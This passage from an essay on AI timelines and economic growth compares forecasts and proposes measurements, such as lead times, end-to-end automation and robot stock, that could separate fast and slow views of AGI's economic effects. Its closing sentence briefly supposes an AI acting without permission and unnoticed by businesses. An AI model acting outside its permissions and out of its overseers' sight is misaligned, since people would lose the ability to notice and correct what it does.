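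In the spring, the same group had already moved its dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), and it then left them almost unchanged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Someone planning a power line around such forecasts would have had to change the plan twice in a year. The November forecast also covers only what AI could do at a desk, and assumes that nobody deliberately slows its development. If physical work and the need for permission delayed everything else, the forecast could be right and growth could still follow Jones and Tonetti's slower path.

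Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how AI development and economic growth affect each other. Investment buys more computing power and better algorithms, which let AI take over a larger share of tasks and do more of each. Output rises, and part of it pays for more computing power. The model's forecasts depend on settings that users choose, such as how easily AI can substitute for people. In the model, displaced workers either move smoothly into the remaining jobs or leave work altogether.

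GATE includes one important source of delay, the extra cost of expanding factories or computing power quickly. But it doesn't distinguish manual tasks from desk work, and assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate both. It also assumes that a planner invests for everyone's benefit, so no regulator refuses a permit and no neighbour objects. Epoch AI acknowledges most of these simplifications. Because of them, GATE is useful for studying how fast investment could drive growth, but of little use for estimating how long it would take to get permission.

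Expert surveys are harder to interpret. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that could outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. Respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions, so the 69-year gap mostly reflects the questions' wording, although Sarma and colleagues attribute part of it to the time needed for adoption.

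In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AI's effects by 2040. The median expert expected AI to rank as a "technology of the century". Electricity was surely one too, and American growth stayed at about 2 per cent a year. The panel disagreed widely about how far AI itself would advance. A quarter gave at most a 30 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. Carollo and colleagues already cite the apparent resolution of one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as an example of AI speeding up research. Those experts seem to have been too cautious about mathematics, which is a reason to take their dates for better AI less seriously, though it doesn't mean they are wrong about the economy.

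Executives and mainstream economists expect much smaller effects than the AI Futures Project does.

| Forecast | What it predicts | Assumption about physical work | Assumption about adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 | None; the forecast leaves it out | None; it counts what AI could do, if nobody deliberately slows development |
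| GATE | Depends on the user's settings | AI takes it over as computing power grows | A planner adopts AI wherever it pays, limited by the cost of fast investment |
| Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues | Productivity 1.4% higher and output 0.8% higher after three years | No sudden change at their own firms | Their firms move gradually beyond today's light use |
| Furman | Labour productivity growth of about 2.5% a year | No industrial explosion | Firms learn by using AI, and some lose productivity at first |

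The executives' and Furman's assumptions are inferred from the size of their forecasts. Most of the disagreement in the table would remain even if everyone accepted the same date for AGI.

### Measurements that would separate the three views

Business adoption rates can't show which view is right, because all three allow for rapid growth in light use. Better tests would measure whether AI completes whole processes, how long its proposals take to produce results, and whether the stock of machines is growing faster. The predictions below assume that AGI has arrived. They follow from the arguments for each view, though few of its supporters have committed to such numbers.

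| Measurement | If AI can act within months | If AI must first build robots and factories | If human steps hold the pace down | Collected now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of processes that run end to end | Jumps within months | Jumps in offices, then in factories over several years | Rises slowly, with people keeping the exceptions | No |
| Lead time from AI proposal to result | Falls to days in much of the economy | Falls for desk work at once and for construction later | Falls little, because approvals and tests remain | Only for a few processes, such as grid connections |
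| Time to install AI at a new site | Days | Days in offices; months where machines need refitting, then less | Still months or years | Partly, in Britain |
| Doubling time of the robot stock | May not change at first | Falls from 6–8 years to 1–2 | Stays at several years | Yes, every year |
| Physical output | Rises quickly up to the limit of existing machines | Doubles in about 4 years, then faster | Grows by a few per cent a year | Yes, every month |

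Installation time would probably change before total output does, because an AI that could learn unfamiliar software like a very good new employee should need less help at each new site. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), a British government survey of 3,503 businesses, covers timescales for adoption and follows an earlier survey on the same topics. But a yearly survey is too slow if AI goes through several versions between rounds. The US Census Bureau could add a question about adoption timescales to its fortnightly survey at little cost, as long as it kept the wording the same each time.

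Lead times would be the next thing to measure, and the most useful for telling the views apart. A company could record when an AI makes a proposal, when somebody approves it, when the work starts and when somebody confirms the result. If AI cut the desk work from a week to an hour but approval still took a month, the company's own procedures would now be the main delay. If approval became quick too and the work still had to wait for a crane, the people who expect robots to matter most would have the better case. Someone needs to start keeping these records before AGI arrives, or there will be nothing to compare the later figures with.

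The share of processes that run end to end without an employee would probably rise after that. This share needs a careful definition, because a bank could count millions of automatic payments as one process or as millions. It would be harder to manipulate a count of cases that no employee handled, within a fixed list of processes such as insurance claims and building permits.

Physical output is easy to measure but changes late. Capacity utilization, a related figure, could give earlier evidence for change within months. American factories have recently run at a little over three quarters of the Federal Reserve's estimate of their sustainable capacity, so running at full capacity would raise output by roughly 30 per cent. If output rose by that much while the number of machines stayed the same, AI would be getting more out of existing infrastructure. A larger rise would need new machines,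 longer hours or much better use of each machine than the Federal Reserve thinks possible.

Figures on the robot stock would come too late to warn of an industrial explosion. Suppose that one January the stock began to double every year. The International Federation of Robotics usually publishes its figures for a year in the following September, which would be 21 months after the growth began. By then the world would have about 3.4 times as many robots as at the start. Spending on factory construction, which is falling in the United States, would give an earlier signal. But it could miss companies that convert existing factories, as Tesla did, so statisticians should also watch orders for motors, gears and machine tools.

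None of these measurements would give much warning of an AI acting without permission, because a business can't report activity that it hasn't noticed.
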